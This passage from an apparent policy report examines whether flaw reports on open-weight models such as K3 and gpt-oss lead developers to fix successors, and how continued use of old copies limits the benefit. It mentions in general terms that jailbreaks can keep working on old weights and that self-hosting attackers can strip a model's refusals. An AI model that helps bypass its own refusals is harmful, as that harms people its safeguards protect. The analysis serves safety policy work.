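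So the K3.1 Pro case is evidence that a developer will change its training to address a known danger, but only weak evidence that a finder's report will prompt the change. Better evidence would be a report on an open-weight model followed by a successor whose developer credits the report, or one that passes the finder's held-back tests after the old model failed them. It is unclear whether any open-weight model has been through this sequence. OpenAI's gpt-oss contest could have started one by giving the company hundreds of reproducible reports, but it is also unclear whether or how OpenAI used them in later training. OpenAI says it received and incorporated outside feedback on its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, but that feedback came before the release and concerned the testing, so it is only loosely comparable to a flaw report.

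### How far old copies limit the gain

A better successor protects people only when they stop using the old model. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The remaining risk depends on how fast people switch to the successor. Suppose use of the old model halves every three months once the successor is out. After a year, about 6% of it is left, and total use after the successor's release adds up to about 4.3 months at the original rate (3 ÷ ln 2). If use halves only once a year, half of it is left after a year, and the total is about 17 months.

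These rates are invented. Inference providers could supply real ones, because they know how many requests each version receives. Download counts are a poor substitute because they miss copies that people keep using and include copies that people never run. For private machines, researchers could repeat the SentinelLABS scan before and after a release and record which versions the open machines offer.

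A provider can move many customers to the new model at once by retiring the old version, but self-hosters decide one by one. Most will probably switch because the new model is better at their tasks, whether or not they have heard of the flaw.

Attackers also want a better model. Someone using K3 to break into software would benefit from moving to K3.1 Pro, which solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks even without the security material. Moving to a safer successor can therefore increase harm if its general abilities have grown faster than its developer has restrained them.

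If the next model resists a jailbreak that worked on the old one, an attacker can either stay with the old model and do without the new one's abilities, or look for another way in. This makes the repair useful on hosted copies, even if the attacker never switches models. The repair helps little when attackers run the model on their own machines, because they can remove its refusals anyway. Removing dangerous material from the training data should hold up better there, because attackers would have to find that material and train the model on it themselves.

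The developer can speed up the move to the new model by keeping the message format the same, so deployers can switch without rewriting their products. It could also take the old weights down from its own page, but researchers would then lose the official version they need to check whether the new model has improved.
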